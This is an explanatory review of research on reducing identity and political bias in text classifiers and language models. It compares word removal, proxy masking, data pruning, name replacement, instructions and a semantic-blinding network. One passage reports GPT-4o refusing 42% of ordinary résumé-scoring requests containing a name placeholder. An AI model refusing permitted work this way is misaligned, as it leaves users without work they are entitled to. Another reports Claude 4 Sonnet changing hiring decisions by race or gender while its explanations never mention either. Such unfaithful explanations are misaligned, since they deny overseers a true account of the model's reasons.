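The Explainer ranks words by their influence on the model's predictions. It uses Integrated Gradients, which moves a text's numerical representation gradually from a blank starting point to its actual value and records how much each word contributes to the change in the output. The Explainer then averages each word's contributions over all its occurrences, so a rare word can rank high if it has a strong effect. In the main experiment, a published toxicity classifier had flagged 36,148 of 153,164 Wikipedia comments. The team ran the Explainer on the flagged comments and kept the top 400 words. A second technique, SHAP, produced 307 of the same 400 words but took about 30 seconds per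 text, compared with 0.2 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

The Identifier selects which of those words refer to one of the nine characteristics protected by the UK Equality Act. Greco and colleagues tried crowdworkers, who selected 108 words, and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, which selected 93. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because its selections matched the two experts' more closely. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. With the two experts, the model's kappa was 0.67 and 0.56, and the crowdworkers' was 0.48 and 0.44. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.81.

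The team's headline figure, that 23% of the most predictive words were protected, comes from the language model, which labelled 93 of the 400 words as protected. The experts' counts would give 17% or 18%. Some of the additional words may still be useful to remove, since the language model also labelled proxies, such as "headscarf" for religion. But it judged each word without a sentence, so it couldn't tell whether "black" described a person or a desk. When the team repeated the labelling with up to ten example sentences per word, only 75% of the labels overlapped. Someone checking for political bias would also have to add a category, because the Equality Act's nine categories do not include party membership.

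The Moderator changes the training data, and the developer then trains a new model on it. Greco and colleagues tested five changes:

- drop every text that contains a protected word
- delete the word and keep the rest of the text
- replace the word with one of the five words closest to it in an embedding
- add new copies of the text, each with a different one of those five words
- replace the word with a broader term, as "animal" is for "dog"

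They trained a new toxicity classifier for each change, starting from BERT, a pretrained transformer. Then they reran the Explainer and the Identifier on the new models.

| Change to the training data | Protected words in the top 400 | Of these, also in the original 93 | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 93 | 0.815 | 0.926 | 0.986 |
| Drop the text | 37 | 16 | 0.816 | 0.934 | 0.981 |
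| Delete the word | 40 | 21 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.981 |
| Replace with one similar word | 56 | 36 | 0.812 | 0.926 | 0.983 |
| Add copies with similar words | 80 | 50 | 0.783 | 0.908 | 0.981 |
| Replace with a broader term | 51 | 32 | 0.812 | 0.927 | 0.983 |

(Macro F1 gives toxic and harmless comments equal importance, while weighted F1 gives more to the larger class.)

Dropping texts reduced the number of protected words by 60% and raised weighted F1 by 0.8 percentage points. Replacement worked less well, probably because the words closest to an identity term are often identity terms themselves. Adding copies did worst on both measures. It enlarged the training set by 108,000 texts, many of which would have contained another group's name.

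The accuracy gain is less certain than the drop in protected words. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell slightly for every new model. Greco and colleagues noticed that the models trained without protected words or texts flagged fewer harmless comments, so F1 may have risen because these models flagged less overall, not because they were better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones. The team also trained the new models itself but used a published model as the original, so a one-point difference could come from the training settings. The safer conclusion is that removing the words did not noticeably harm accuracy.

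The table also shows new identity words replacing old ones. After the team dropped texts, there were 37 protected words, 21 of which were not among the original 93. A developer could run the three steps again on the new model, though each round removes more data.

#### Results on other tasks

Greco and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other problems. They looked for toxic language in 439,163 employee reviews of companies, predicted the sentiment of about 200,000 tweets and Reddit comments on India's 2019 election, and predicted occupations from online biographies. The table gives the number of protected words among the most influential words, and the F1 scores of the original model and the model trained without the deleted words.

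| Task | Original | Texts dropped | Words deleted | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, company reviews | 76 of 400 | 16 | 19 | 0.815 → 0.825 |
| Sentiment, most negative words | 16 of 200 | 8 | 16 | 0.96 → 0.96 |
| Sentiment, most positive words | 11 of 200 | 5 | 11 | 0.96 → 0.96 |
| Occupation: nurse | 43 of 400 | – | 27 | 0.939 → 0.930 |
| Occupation: attorney | 18 of 400 | – | 8 | 0.943 → 0.943 |
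| Occupation: journalist | 32 of 400 | – | 18 | 0.886 → 0.887 |
| Occupation: physician | 24 of 400 | – | 16 | 0.936 → 0.939 |

Toxicity in company reviews improved most, with a fall of 79% when the team dropped texts. For occupations, deleting words reduced the count by 43% on average. When the team deleted only gendered words, the number of influential gendered words fell by 79% on average, but this average is based on very few words. The nurse model went from eleven to two, and the other three models started with only two or three.

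In the sentiment task, deleting words did not reduce the number of protected words that influenced the model. Nearly all the original ones lost their influence, but an equal number of new ones gained it. The procedure may have contributed to this, because the team deleted words that signalled negative sentiment only from the negative training texts, and words that signalled positive sentiment only from the positive ones. If a group's name is deleted from the negative texts but stays in the others, the model can learn to treat the name as a sign of neutral or positive sentiment. Deleting the word from every text would avoid this.

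All these results are counts of influential words. Counting them tests fairness through unawareness directly, but it treats every word as equally important and doesn't measure the subgroup error gap. A classifier could rely on 37 identity words instead of 93 and still flag most harmless comments about gay people if "gay" were one of the 37.

### When deleting the words does not reduce the errors

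In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (2022), Panda, Kobren and colleagues trained BERT on about 96,000 Wikipedia comments and measured its errors by group. "Gay" appeared in 0.5% of the comments but in 3% of the toxic ones, so a comment containing it was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. They then tested the classifier on 89,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting each of 50 identity terms into the same toxic and harmless templates. The classifier flagged nearly every harmless sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual" as toxic.

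Masking the 50 terms in the training comments did not reduce the average false positive rate across terms, which was 7.3% before masking and 7.7% after. The rate remained very high for "gay" and "homosexual".

Panda and colleagues suspected that other words were standing in for the masked ones, so their own method, D-BIAS, masks these proxies as well. It finds them by checking which words occur together with an identity term more often than chance would predict. If p(w) and p(a) are the shares of texts that contain word w and identity term a, and p(w, a) is the share that contain both, the score is

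nPMI(w, a) = log[ p(w, a) / (p(w) × p(a)) ] / −log p(w, a)

Normalised pointwise mutual information compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance. It is 1 if they always appear together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they almost never appear together. Suppose "gay" and another word each appear in 1% of comments, and both appear in 0.5%. If they were independent, both would appear in 0.01%, so they appear together 50 times as often as expected, and the score is log 50 / −log 0.005 = 3.91 / 5.30 = 0.74. D-BIAS masks a word throughout the training data if its score with any identity term reaches a threshold, which the team chose by its effect on accuracy.

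| Masked in training | False positives, templates | False positives, real comments | Accuracy, templates | Accuracy, real comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3% | 3.6% | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| Identity terms | 7.7% | 3.4% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| Words at random (30%) | 7.7% | 4.9% | 96.0% | 98.4% |
| Identity terms and proxies (D-BIAS) | 1.8% | 1.7% | 96.6% | 98.1% |

The false positive rates are averages over identity terms. Masking words at random gave no benefit, so the improvement depends on which words D-BIAS hides.

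For "gay", the paper gives the new false positive rate on the templates as about 18% in one place and 38% in another. The lower figure fits the other results better. The original classifier labeled every sentence with "gay" toxic and was right about half the time, so about half of these sentences were toxic. With a false positive rate of 38%, the new classifier's accuracy on them could be at most 81%, but the paper reports 83%. With either figure, the false positive rate fell by more than 60% from the original 100%.

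The method can make a model miss toxic comments while barely changing its overall accuracy. The words most closely associated with "gay" in these comments included slurs, "sucks" and "die", which are themselves evidence of abuse. On real comments, D-BIAS halved the false positive rate for comments that mention a group, but average accuracy on those comments fell from 90.7% to 89.8%, so it probably missed more of the toxic ones. The search finds only words near an identity term, so it can miss words that people use in place of the term, or phrases whose separate words are harmless.

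Panda and colleagues attribute the failure of simple masking to pretraining, during which BERT learned to associate "gay" with words that often appear near it online. Training on toxicity labels then teaches the model that some of those words are toxic. When "gay" appears in a new sentence, the association may raise the toxicity score, even though the classifier was never trained on a labeled text containing the word. They cite an earlier study by Steed and others, in which deleting identity terms reduced bias only in models that had not been pretrained. Their own experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because they used only pretrained models.

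Simple masking sometimes reduces bias in pretrained models. When Panda and colleagues predicted occupations from biographies, hiding names and pronouns narrowed the error gap between women and men, and hiding proxies for gender narrowed it further.

#### Why the two studies can both be right

Greco and colleagues found that removing words worked on a BERT toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Panda and colleagues found that it did not work on nearly the same kind of model and data, but the two groups measured different things. A word removed from the training data can drop out of the 400 most influential words and still have enough influence to push a short sentence above the classifier's threshold. The number of influential words can also fall by 60% because dozens of uncommon words drop out, while the few that cause most of the false positives remain.

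The word lists also differed. Panda and colleagues masked 50 identity terms in their simple test, while Greco and colleagues removed 93 words chosen for their effect on the classifier. Some of those 93 words were proxies, so the method partly resembled D-BIAS.

Greco and colleagues' results contain a sign of the problem that Panda and colleagues describe. After the team deleted the 93 words from the training texts, 21 of them were still among the new model's 400 most influential words. The new model had started from BERT's pretrained weights, and the labeled texts used to train it on toxicity should not have contained those words. Unless the deletion missed some occurrences, the 21 words' influence must have come from pretraining and from related words. A developer who uses NLPGuard should therefore also measure false positive rates on harmless sentences about each group.

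### Dropping whole texts: the pruned Polish model

Pruning removes a text's labels along with its words, so it is a good way to test whether biased annotations caused a model's bias. After their audit of the Polish emotion model, Plisiecki and colleagues searched its training set for the surnames of the 24 politicians and read each match to confirm whom it referred to. They removed the 459 texts they found, just under 6% of the 7,999 in the training set. No more than 71 were about any one politician. They then trained a second model with the same settings and repeated the regressions of valence on party and gender.

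| | Names alone | Neutral sentences | Political sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, original model | 66.5% | 52.0% | 66.2% |
| Variance explained, pruned model | 42.1% | 22.4% | 10.4% |
| Adjusted for chance, original model | 54.7% | 37.0% | 55.6% |
| Adjusted for chance, pruned model | 24.0% | −1.9% | −17.6% |
| Permutation p-value, original model | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Permutation p-value, pruned model | 0.076 | 0.101 | 0.202 |

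In both kinds of sentence, party and gender now explain less than the roughly 24% expected by chance, but some of the pattern remains for names alone. The differences between groups also shrank. For example, the gap between the ruling coalition and Koalicja Obywatelska fell from 5.8 points to 1.6 for names alone and from 2.3 to 0.8 in political sentences.

This doesn't show that the bias disappeared from the sentences. A test with only 22 politicians can easily miss a modest effect, and every opposition party still scored above the ruling coalition for all three kinds of stimulus. But all these comparisons use the ruling coalition as the baseline, so a low score for its politicians alone would produce the whole pattern.

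Some of the remaining bias may come from texts that pruning missed. Jarosław Kaczyński was the most mentioned politician, but texts about his twin brother Lech, a former president from the same party, stayed in the training set, so the model could still learn an association with their surname. This could affect the results more than a missed text about anyone else, because Jarosław has the most weight in the regression. References to parties or their policies could have a similar effect without naming any of the 24 politicians.

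Pretraining is another possible source. Plisiecki and colleagues could have separated its effect from that of the missed texts by also pruning the texts about Lech, or by measuring how close each name was to positive and negative words in the transformer before fine-tuning.

The experiment is fairly good evidence that the labelled texts caused much of the bias. Removing 6% of the data weakened the link with party for all three kinds of stimulus, which would be unlikely if those texts had not contributed to the bias. However, the team compared only one pruned model with one original, and retraining alone changes a network's scores somewhat. A model trained after removing 459 random texts would have shown how much. Pruning also removes both the texts and the annotators' ratings of them, so the experiment cannot show whether the ratings were biased or the texts about some politicians were really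 more negative.

The published results include the original model's accuracy but not the pruned model's, so the effect of pruning on accuracy is unknown. Removing so few texts would probably not reduce accuracy on general political posts. Accuracy might fall more on posts about these 24 politicians, since the pruned model's training data contains no examples of them.

Plisiecki and colleagues do not recommend pruning, because it leaves some sources of bias in place and is difficult in practice. *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* adds that anyone who removes training texts has to know in advance which bias to look for. Removing texts that mention these politicians, for example, would not correct a bias about trade unions.

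### Deleting, replacing or dropping

The choice of method depends first on how common the identity words are. Dropping the texts that contain them is practical when there are few, as in the Polish data, and it is the only one of these methods that also removes biased labels. It isn't practical for biographies, because nearly all of them contain "he" or "she". Greco and colleagues recommend deleting only the words in such cases and when the training set is small.

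Deleting a word can damage the sentence. "I hate Muslims" becomes "I hate", which no longer attacks anyone. Replacing the word with a neutral token keeps the grammar and shows that a word was removed. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in language models' reasoning, uses neutral tokens for this reason, and avoids swapping in another identity because that would introduce a new attribute. It replaces a three-token sensitive phrase with three neutral tokens so that the rest of the text keeps its position. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest a more informative option, a separate placeholder for each category, such as one for gender and one for public figures' names. A placeholder for religion would show the model that a comment mentions a religion but not which one.

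A developer can also mask words only some of the time. In training classifiers of social media posts about disasters, *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (2025) randomly masks words that the model relies on too heavily, so that it has to use the context more. For identity words this would be weaker than full masking, because the model would still learn from the texts in which the word remains.

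#### Masking at use as well as in training

If identity words are masked only in the training data, the model will still encounter them in use. In the D-BIAS experiment, Panda and colleagues masked identity terms in the training comments but not in the test sentences. The false positive rate varied widely between terms, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. It could not have varied if the terms had been masked in the test sentences too. A classifier trained without labelled examples of "gay" relies on whatever it learned about the word in pretraining.

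If identity words are masked only when the model is used, the model receives a token it never saw in training, so its output may be unreliable. The safest approach is to run the same masking program, with the same word list, on the training texts and on everything the model later receives.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested full masking on two tasks, and the swap gap fell to practically zero in both. For toxic comments, accuracy barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.2%. For hate speech, it fell only from 75.1% to 74.1%, but the classifier recognised far fewer hateful texts (73.2%, down from 83.7%) and correctly classified more harmless ones (74.9%, up from 66.5%). Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed hate speech but cause more false alarms. It would not recover all of the lost performance, because AUC also fell, from 0.828 to 0.813. The hate speech came from a white supremacist forum,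 where the group that a post names may be a strong clue to whether the post is hateful.

Masking everywhere can also transfer the bias to the mask. If identity terms appear mostly in toxic comments, so will the token that replaces them, and the classifier will learn to treat it as a sign of toxicity. This is a likely reason Garg and colleagues' masked classifier flagged harmless sentences.

Dixon and colleagues had instead proposed balancing the training set by adding harmless texts that contain the identity terms. They reported less bias and no loss of overall quality. When Klu and Sethi repeated the experiment, using their lexicon to find the texts, the classifier performed more evenly across groups but worse overall. Balancing leaves identity words in the data, but a developer can combine it with masking so that the neutral token appears in enough harmless comments.

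Developers who use a large language model as a classifier usually cannot change its training data. Such models still react to identity words. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four recent ones on hate speech templates, changing only the group named in each sentence. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) between 95% and 97%. Yet changing the group reversed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 and 0.9% for MiniMax. Developers who cannot change the training data can mask identity words only in the input, and the mask must still indicate that the sentence names a group of people, or the model may no longer recognise the attack.

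## Replacing names before a language model reads the text

Some of the best-known large language models, including GPT and Claude, run only on their developers' servers, and users can't change the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Other developers publish their weights, but retraining a large model takes more time and computing power than most users have. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, call fine-tuning increasingly impractical for this reason and note that recent attempts to reduce bias mostly change the prompt instead.

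A user who controls only the input can either replace the name before the model reads the text or instruct the model to ignore the name. Replacing the name has worked better in tests.

### 1,319 politicians in 450 sentences

Elbouanani and colleagues, whose inconsistency score measures how much a model's labels vary with the name, tested name replacement on a large scale. They took politicians from the database Wikidata, counted how often each appeared in a collection of news articles, and sampled 1,319 of the most mentioned. The sample covered many countries and seven political positions from far left to far right, plus a category for broad "big tent" parties. They could not balance it by gender, and three quarters of the politicians were men, including nine in ten of those on the far right.

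The 450 sentences came from European news reports. Human annotators had labelled the sentiment towards a person named in each one, and the team chose 150 each of positive, neutral and negative. The team wrote a male and a female version of every sentence so that the pronouns would match the name. There were also versions in French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and native speakers checked the machine translations into the last three.

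Putting every politician's name into every sentence gave 593,550 predictions for each model in each language, or nearly 25 million across seven models and six languages. The models ranged from small ones such as Mistral-7B, with about 7 billion weights, to Llama 3-70B and Qwen-72B, and also included GPT-4o-mini. All are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to them.

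Politicians of the left, centre-left and centre received more positive labels than average, and those of the right and far right received more negative ones. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages. In English, French, Spanish and Russian, all seven models rated left-wing politicians significantly higher than far-right ones. In Chinese and Arabic, all did except two small models: Mistral-7B in both languages (p = 0.39 in each) and Qwen-7B in Arabic (p = 0.28).

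Larger models gave more biased sentiment labels. In both pairs the team could compare, Llama 3-8B with 70B and Qwen-7B with 72B, the larger model favoured the left and centre-left more strongly and penalised the far right more. The larger Qwen model's labels also agreed more across languages. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that large models absorb more of the implicit patterns in their training data. Small models also misread more sentences, and random mistakes would make any difference between parties harder to detect.

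Scores for individuals varied far more than the averages for parties. With −1 for a negative label and +1 for a positive one, Adolf Hitler averaged −0.81, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23. Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought the Mafia, and John F. Kennedy were at the other end, with averages of +0.14 and +0.13.

The prompt may have contributed a little to these scores. It contained nine labelled examples of the task, and of the three negative ones, one was about Le Pen and two were about Angela Merkel. A user who masks names in the texts should also mask them in the examples.

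### Invented names

The team then asked GPT-4 to invent a counterpart for each politician with the same gender, birth year and country of origin, avoiding real names and names it had already used. The models rated all the sentences again with the invented names.

Inconsistency fell and accuracy rose slightly in most of the 42 combinations of model and language. CEA-List, the team's research institute, makes a stronger claim in *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, saying that replacing the names can cut political bias in half "without affecting performance". The paper plots the changes for each combination but doesn't print the values, so "half" is best read as a rough summary.

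Average scores for the invented names spanned a range of 0.09, compared with 0.42 between Falcone and Le Pen. The highest-scoring invented name, Talita Ribeiro, averaged +0.036, and the lowest two, Vladimir Antonov and János Sárközi, averaged −0.057.

The invented names kept each politician's gender, age and nationality, so they also worked as a control group. If those attributes had caused most of the bias, it would have remained after the replacement. Most of it disappeared, so the models must have been reacting mainly to what they had learned about the real people. This includes more than their party, since Hitler's score presumably reflects his crimes more than his place on a left-to-right scale.

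The improvement in accuracy may not carry over to ordinary use, because the experiment compared invented names with the names of real politicians that the team had put into other people's sentences. An unedited news report is actually about the person it names, so what the model has learned about that person may sometimes help it predict the right label. A user should therefore compare the model's accuracy on the masked and original text before expecting any gain.

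### What the invented names left in place

Some differences between political positions remained even though the new names had no political associations. The replacement hid who the politicians were but preserved two cues that correlated with their politics, gender and name origin. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and women were more common among the left-wing politicians. The models also rated Russian and other non-Western names lower, and Russian names were more common on the far left.

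The gender difference may not come from the names alone, since the female versions of the sentences also contained "she" and "her". Replacing the names with gender-neutral ones would leave those pronouns in the text.

Non-Western names also don't consistently score lower. Of the ten highest-scoring invented names, nine appear to be women's, and three of those are Japanese or Indian. The ten lowest all appear to be men's. Five of them are Russian, two are Hungarian, and one, Reginald Tyndall, is English.

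Several of the lowest-scoring names have unfortunate associations. John Tyndall founded the far-right British National Party, and Rafael Trujillo, who shares a surname with the invented Lázaro Trujillo, was dictator of the Dominican Republic. GPT-4 had been told to avoid real names, but Boris Gromov is the name of a Russian general who became governor of the Moscow region. These may be coincidences, and the effects are small, but the associations are another possible explanation for some of the low scores. Elbouanani and colleagues recommend checking that neither part of an invented name is politically charged.

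The team kept gender and nationality so that it could isolate the effect of politics. Someone who only wants fairer labels doesn't need to keep them and could give every politician the same invented name. Sentences that differed only in the politician's name would then become identical and get the same label, as in any swap test of a masked model.

#### Countries in Polish headlines

In a 2026 article, Choczyńska tested GPT-4o-mini on Polish economic news headlines by changing the country, political party or gender they mentioned. The sentiment score for the same sentence differed consistently with the country. Explicit references to parties and gender also changed the scores, but considerably less.

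This doesn't contradict the experiment with politicians, which included the same model, because a party label in an economic headline is a different stimulus from the name of a famous politician. Both studies indicate that hiding politicians' names would leave another source of bias if the text also mentions their countries.

Choczyńska proposes having the GPT model mask references to countries and nationalities before the headline is scored. This may help if the score is meant to measure only the tone of the wording, but judging the headline's economic meaning requires knowing the country. Inflation of 5% is good news in a country where it was 40% a year ago and bad news where it was 2%.

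### Telling the model to ignore the name

An instruction is easier to add than a masking program, and it leaves the text intact. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared the two remedies. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and presented each one under 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored each candidate from 1 to 10 for two jobs. The three conditions (the name alone, the name with an instruction, and the name hidden) required 43,200 model calls in total.

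Women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé when the name was visible. Instructing the models to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" and not to infer gender from the name reduced the gap by an estimated 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Measured in standard deviations of the paired differences, the gap narrowed from 0.38 to 0.29 for GPT-4o and from 0.31 to 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but widened from 0.07 to 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B.

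In the third condition, a privacy filter replaced the name with a placeholder marking a private person. The replacement removed 0.135 points of a 0.139-point gap in the four models that could be analysed. Because the male and female versions of each prompt were now identical, the result shows only that the name indicated gender in these résumés. Real résumés by men and women differ in other ways, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that language cues and hobbies can still reveal a candidate's group after anonymisation.

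The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute this to a conflict with its content safety filter. They tested only one placeholder and one wording of the instruction, so other placeholders or wordings might work better.

#### When the prompt becomes more realistic

Earlier studies found that anti-bias instructions worked, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, explain why those results may have been too optimistic. They tested four instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In simple prompts, which gave a model little more than a résumé and a request for a decision, the four instructions together kept the average bias close to zero.

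The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Under the same instructions, Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Where there was a bias, it always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

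Deleting the careers page's language about diversity, which had seemed the likely cause of the bias, made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the models' reasoning did not help to detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal representations, which requires access to the weights.

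An instruction that passes a test on short template sentences may therefore fail once the prompt includes a newspaper's editorial guidelines or a moderation policy. Only running the swap test on the complete prompt will show whether it does.

#### Ignoring a name is different from not knowing it

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model can answer as it would have if it had never seen a person's race and gender. People are bad at setting aside what they know. For example, someone who knows how an event turned out can't accurately estimate what they would have predicted beforehand.

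A researcher can directly check how identity information affects a language model's answer by giving it the same text without that information. The study used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with every combination of two genders and four racial groups. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and used "they". The table shows the average distance, in log-odds of "yes", between a model's answers with and without the person's race and gender.

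| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redact the text, then answer in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Even without an instruction, GPT-4.1's answers were an average distance of 3.85 from the blind ones, equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds of "yes" by 47.

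The instructions did partly reduce the systematic differences between groups. Both findings can be true because an instruction can push the answers for every group in the same direction. Qwen, for example, became more inclined to say "yes" to everyone. The smaller differences between groups would look like progress in a swap test, even though the decisions now depended on an instruction about race and gender that was irrelevant to the merits of the case. The instructions also overcorrected some answers. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 before the researchers asked it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, and women by 1.95 afterwards.

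The last row of the table matters most for anyone who plans to replace names. The researchers wrote the redacted text themselves, so it was correct, and presented it as the model's own work. The answers were still far from the blind ones because the original text remained earlier in the conversation. When the models were given the answer of a separate copy that had seen only the redacted text, they mostly adopted it, and the distance from the blind answers fell below what it was with no instruction.

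All three studies tested decisions about people, and Elbouanani and colleagues didn't test an instruction to disregard names. Such an instruction may work better when a model labels the sentiment of a sentence, but until someone tests this, replacing the name is the safer choice.

### How to replace a name

Suppose the text is "Marine Le Pen opposed the budget. Le Pen said her party would vote against it." The first step is to find every mention of her. Programs for named entity recognition, which mark the names of people, places and organisations, do this automatically, but the one used in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) to anonymise a training corpus missed 10% to 13% of mentions. Most of the missed names were probably rare. For a study of particular politicians, adding a list of their names and nicknames should catch many of the mentions the program misses.

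The second step is to choose the replacement, and each type has drawbacks:

- An invented name keeps the sentence natural but suggests a gender and nationality, and may belong to a real person. The user should check it against a list of public figures.
- A placeholder avoids this but can cause refusals, as it did with GPT-4o. Its wording can also affect the answer. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of language models' bias about international conflicts, the model GLM-4.7 preferred one of the two labels that stood for the countries.
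- Deleting the name, one of the options in *What is in a name?* (2025), removes the very person towards whom the model should rate the sentiment.
- *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) exchanges real names between texts. This hides which text belongs to whom, but a model would then apply its opinion of one politician to a sentence about another.

*Poli-Bias* also masked the names of fictional countries, about which a model has no prior knowledge, to measure the effect of the replacement itself. Masking lowered Claude's scores by 0.25 points for real pairs of countries and 0.05 for fictional ones, so the placeholders alone explain little of the change. A user could run the same test with invented politicians.

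The third step is to make the substitution consistent. If "Marine Le Pen" becomes "Sylvie Arnoux", then "Le Pen" must become "Arnoux", or the model will treat them as two people. *Knowledgeless Language Models* skipped this step, called coreference resolution, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" generally received different tokens. The replacement must also fit the grammar. English needs matching pronouns, but in Arabic the verb also changes with the subject's gender, and a Polish surname needs the right case ending. Choosing a replacement of the same gender avoids most of these changes but keeps the gender cue.

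Finally, the user sends only the altered text to the model, in a new conversation, and keeps the list of substitutions elsewhere. After the model answers, a program attaches the label to the real politician and restores the name in any explanation the model wrote.

#### When the text still identifies the person

Replacing "Donald Trump" in "US President Donald Trump" hides very little and makes the sentence false. Elbouanani and colleagues discarded such sentences. They rejected one about "IMF director Christine Lagarde" because her job title identified her, and one about Merkel's talks with Germany's Social Democrats because the event identified her. They also rejected one containing "Merkozy", a joint nickname for Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy. Someone analysing a newspaper archive has to rate these sentences as well, so replacing names will probably reduce bias less there than it did in the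 experiment.

Masking contextual clues as well as names makes the subjects of a text harder to identify. When *Poli-Bias* replaced only the names of two countries in active conflict, GLM-4.7 could still pick both from a list of candidates in 45% of cases. When the researchers also masked nationalities, capitals, leaders and characteristic places, the figure fell to 10%. For a politician, the equivalent would be masking the party, the office, the constituency and the names of close allies.

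Each mask also removes information the model may need. If a report says that a minister broke an election promise, changing "minister" to "person" makes it harder to see why this is a criticism. Changing it to "senior politician" keeps most of the meaning and still fits many more people than "minister" does.

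## Building a model that sees only emotion scores and grammar

Masking hides only the words that someone has listed or a program has found, whereas semantic blinding withholds every word. The model instead receives emotion scores and a grammatical label for each word. "Gay" and "straight" are both adjectives, so swapping one for the other in a sentence changes the model's input only if their emotion scores differ.

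Plisiecki (2025), in *Words, Vectors, and Feelings*, presents this design, the Semantic Propagation Graph Neural Network (SProp GNN), as a response to the political bias in the Polish emotion model. A graph here is a set of points with links between them, and a graph neural network makes predictions by passing numbers along the links.

### How the model processes a sentence

Given the sentence "I am not happy", a word-level model first gives each word an emotion score. Plisiecki and Sobieszek (2023), in *Extrapolation of affective norms using transformer-based neural networks*, built the models for valence and arousal. They fine-tuned transformers on people's ratings of single words, 13,915 in English and 4,900 in Polish, so that the models could also score words nobody had rated. On words held back from training, the valence predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.95 in English and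 0.93 in Polish. For arousal, the correlations were 0.76 in English and 0.86 in Polish.

In the example, only "happy" gets a score. The program skips negations, punctuation and stop words, which are very common words such as "I" and "am".

Next, a parser called spaCy works out the grammar and turns the sentence into a graph, with a point for each word. "Am" is the main verb, with links to "I" (its subject), "not" (a negation) and "happy" (its complement). The program also adds a point for the whole sentence and links it to every word. In longer texts, it links the sentence points to each other in order. The graph represents "happy" only by a positive score, the label "adjective", its position in the sentence and its links.

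The graph network then passes the scores along the links. Each point j starts with a list of numbers, hⱼ, which the network calculates from the word's emotion scores and position. For each link from j to i, it calculates a scaling factor:

sᵢⱼ = tanh(W · [hⱼ, tᵢ, tⱼ, eᵢⱼ] + c)

Here tᵢ and tⱼ represent the two words' parts of speech, eᵢⱼ represents the type of link, and W and c are numbers the network learns in training. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so a link can pass a number on at nearly full strength, weaken it or reverse its sign. Each point then adds up what it receives:

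h′ᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ · hⱼ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network gives each point a weight, multiplies the point's numbers by that weight and adds the results together, a step called attention pooling. A few final layers turn the total into a valence between 0 and 1, or a probability for each emotion class.

Training on labelled texts changes only the graph network, while the word scores stay fixed. Unlike a transformer, the SProp GNN therefore cannot link a politician's surname to the annotators' dislike of that politician. It can only adjust rules that apply to every word with a similar score and grammatical role, so most of the annotators' bias towards one person acts as random error during training.

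The English valence model has about 1.5 million parameters, while the transformer Plisiecki compared it with has 125 million. The 1.5 million excludes the word-level model, which is also a transformer. A user can avoid running that model every time by scoring a large vocabulary once and storing the results as a dictionary.

### The problem with "not"

The model trained on EmoBank gave "I am happy" a valence of 0.68 and "I am not happy" a valence of 0.43. In the second sentence, the pooling step gave much more weight to "not", so the model had apparently learned that negation matters.

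The model had not learned which word a negation applies to. *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* reports a valence of 0.69 for "I am happy, and tall" but 0.43 for "I am happy, and not tall", even though "not" has nothing to do with happiness there. Adding "not" lowered the valence by 0.26 in this sentence and by 0.25 in the sentence where it did negate "happy".

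The network's design may be part of the reason. It has a single layer, which moves information by one link, but "happy" and "not" are two links apart in "I am not happy". "Not" therefore can't reverse the number that "happy" sends out. The two can combine only afterwards, when the network adds up the numbers at a shared point or pools the whole sentence. Plisiecki's explanation, that sentences like the one about being tall are rare in the training data, could also be true.

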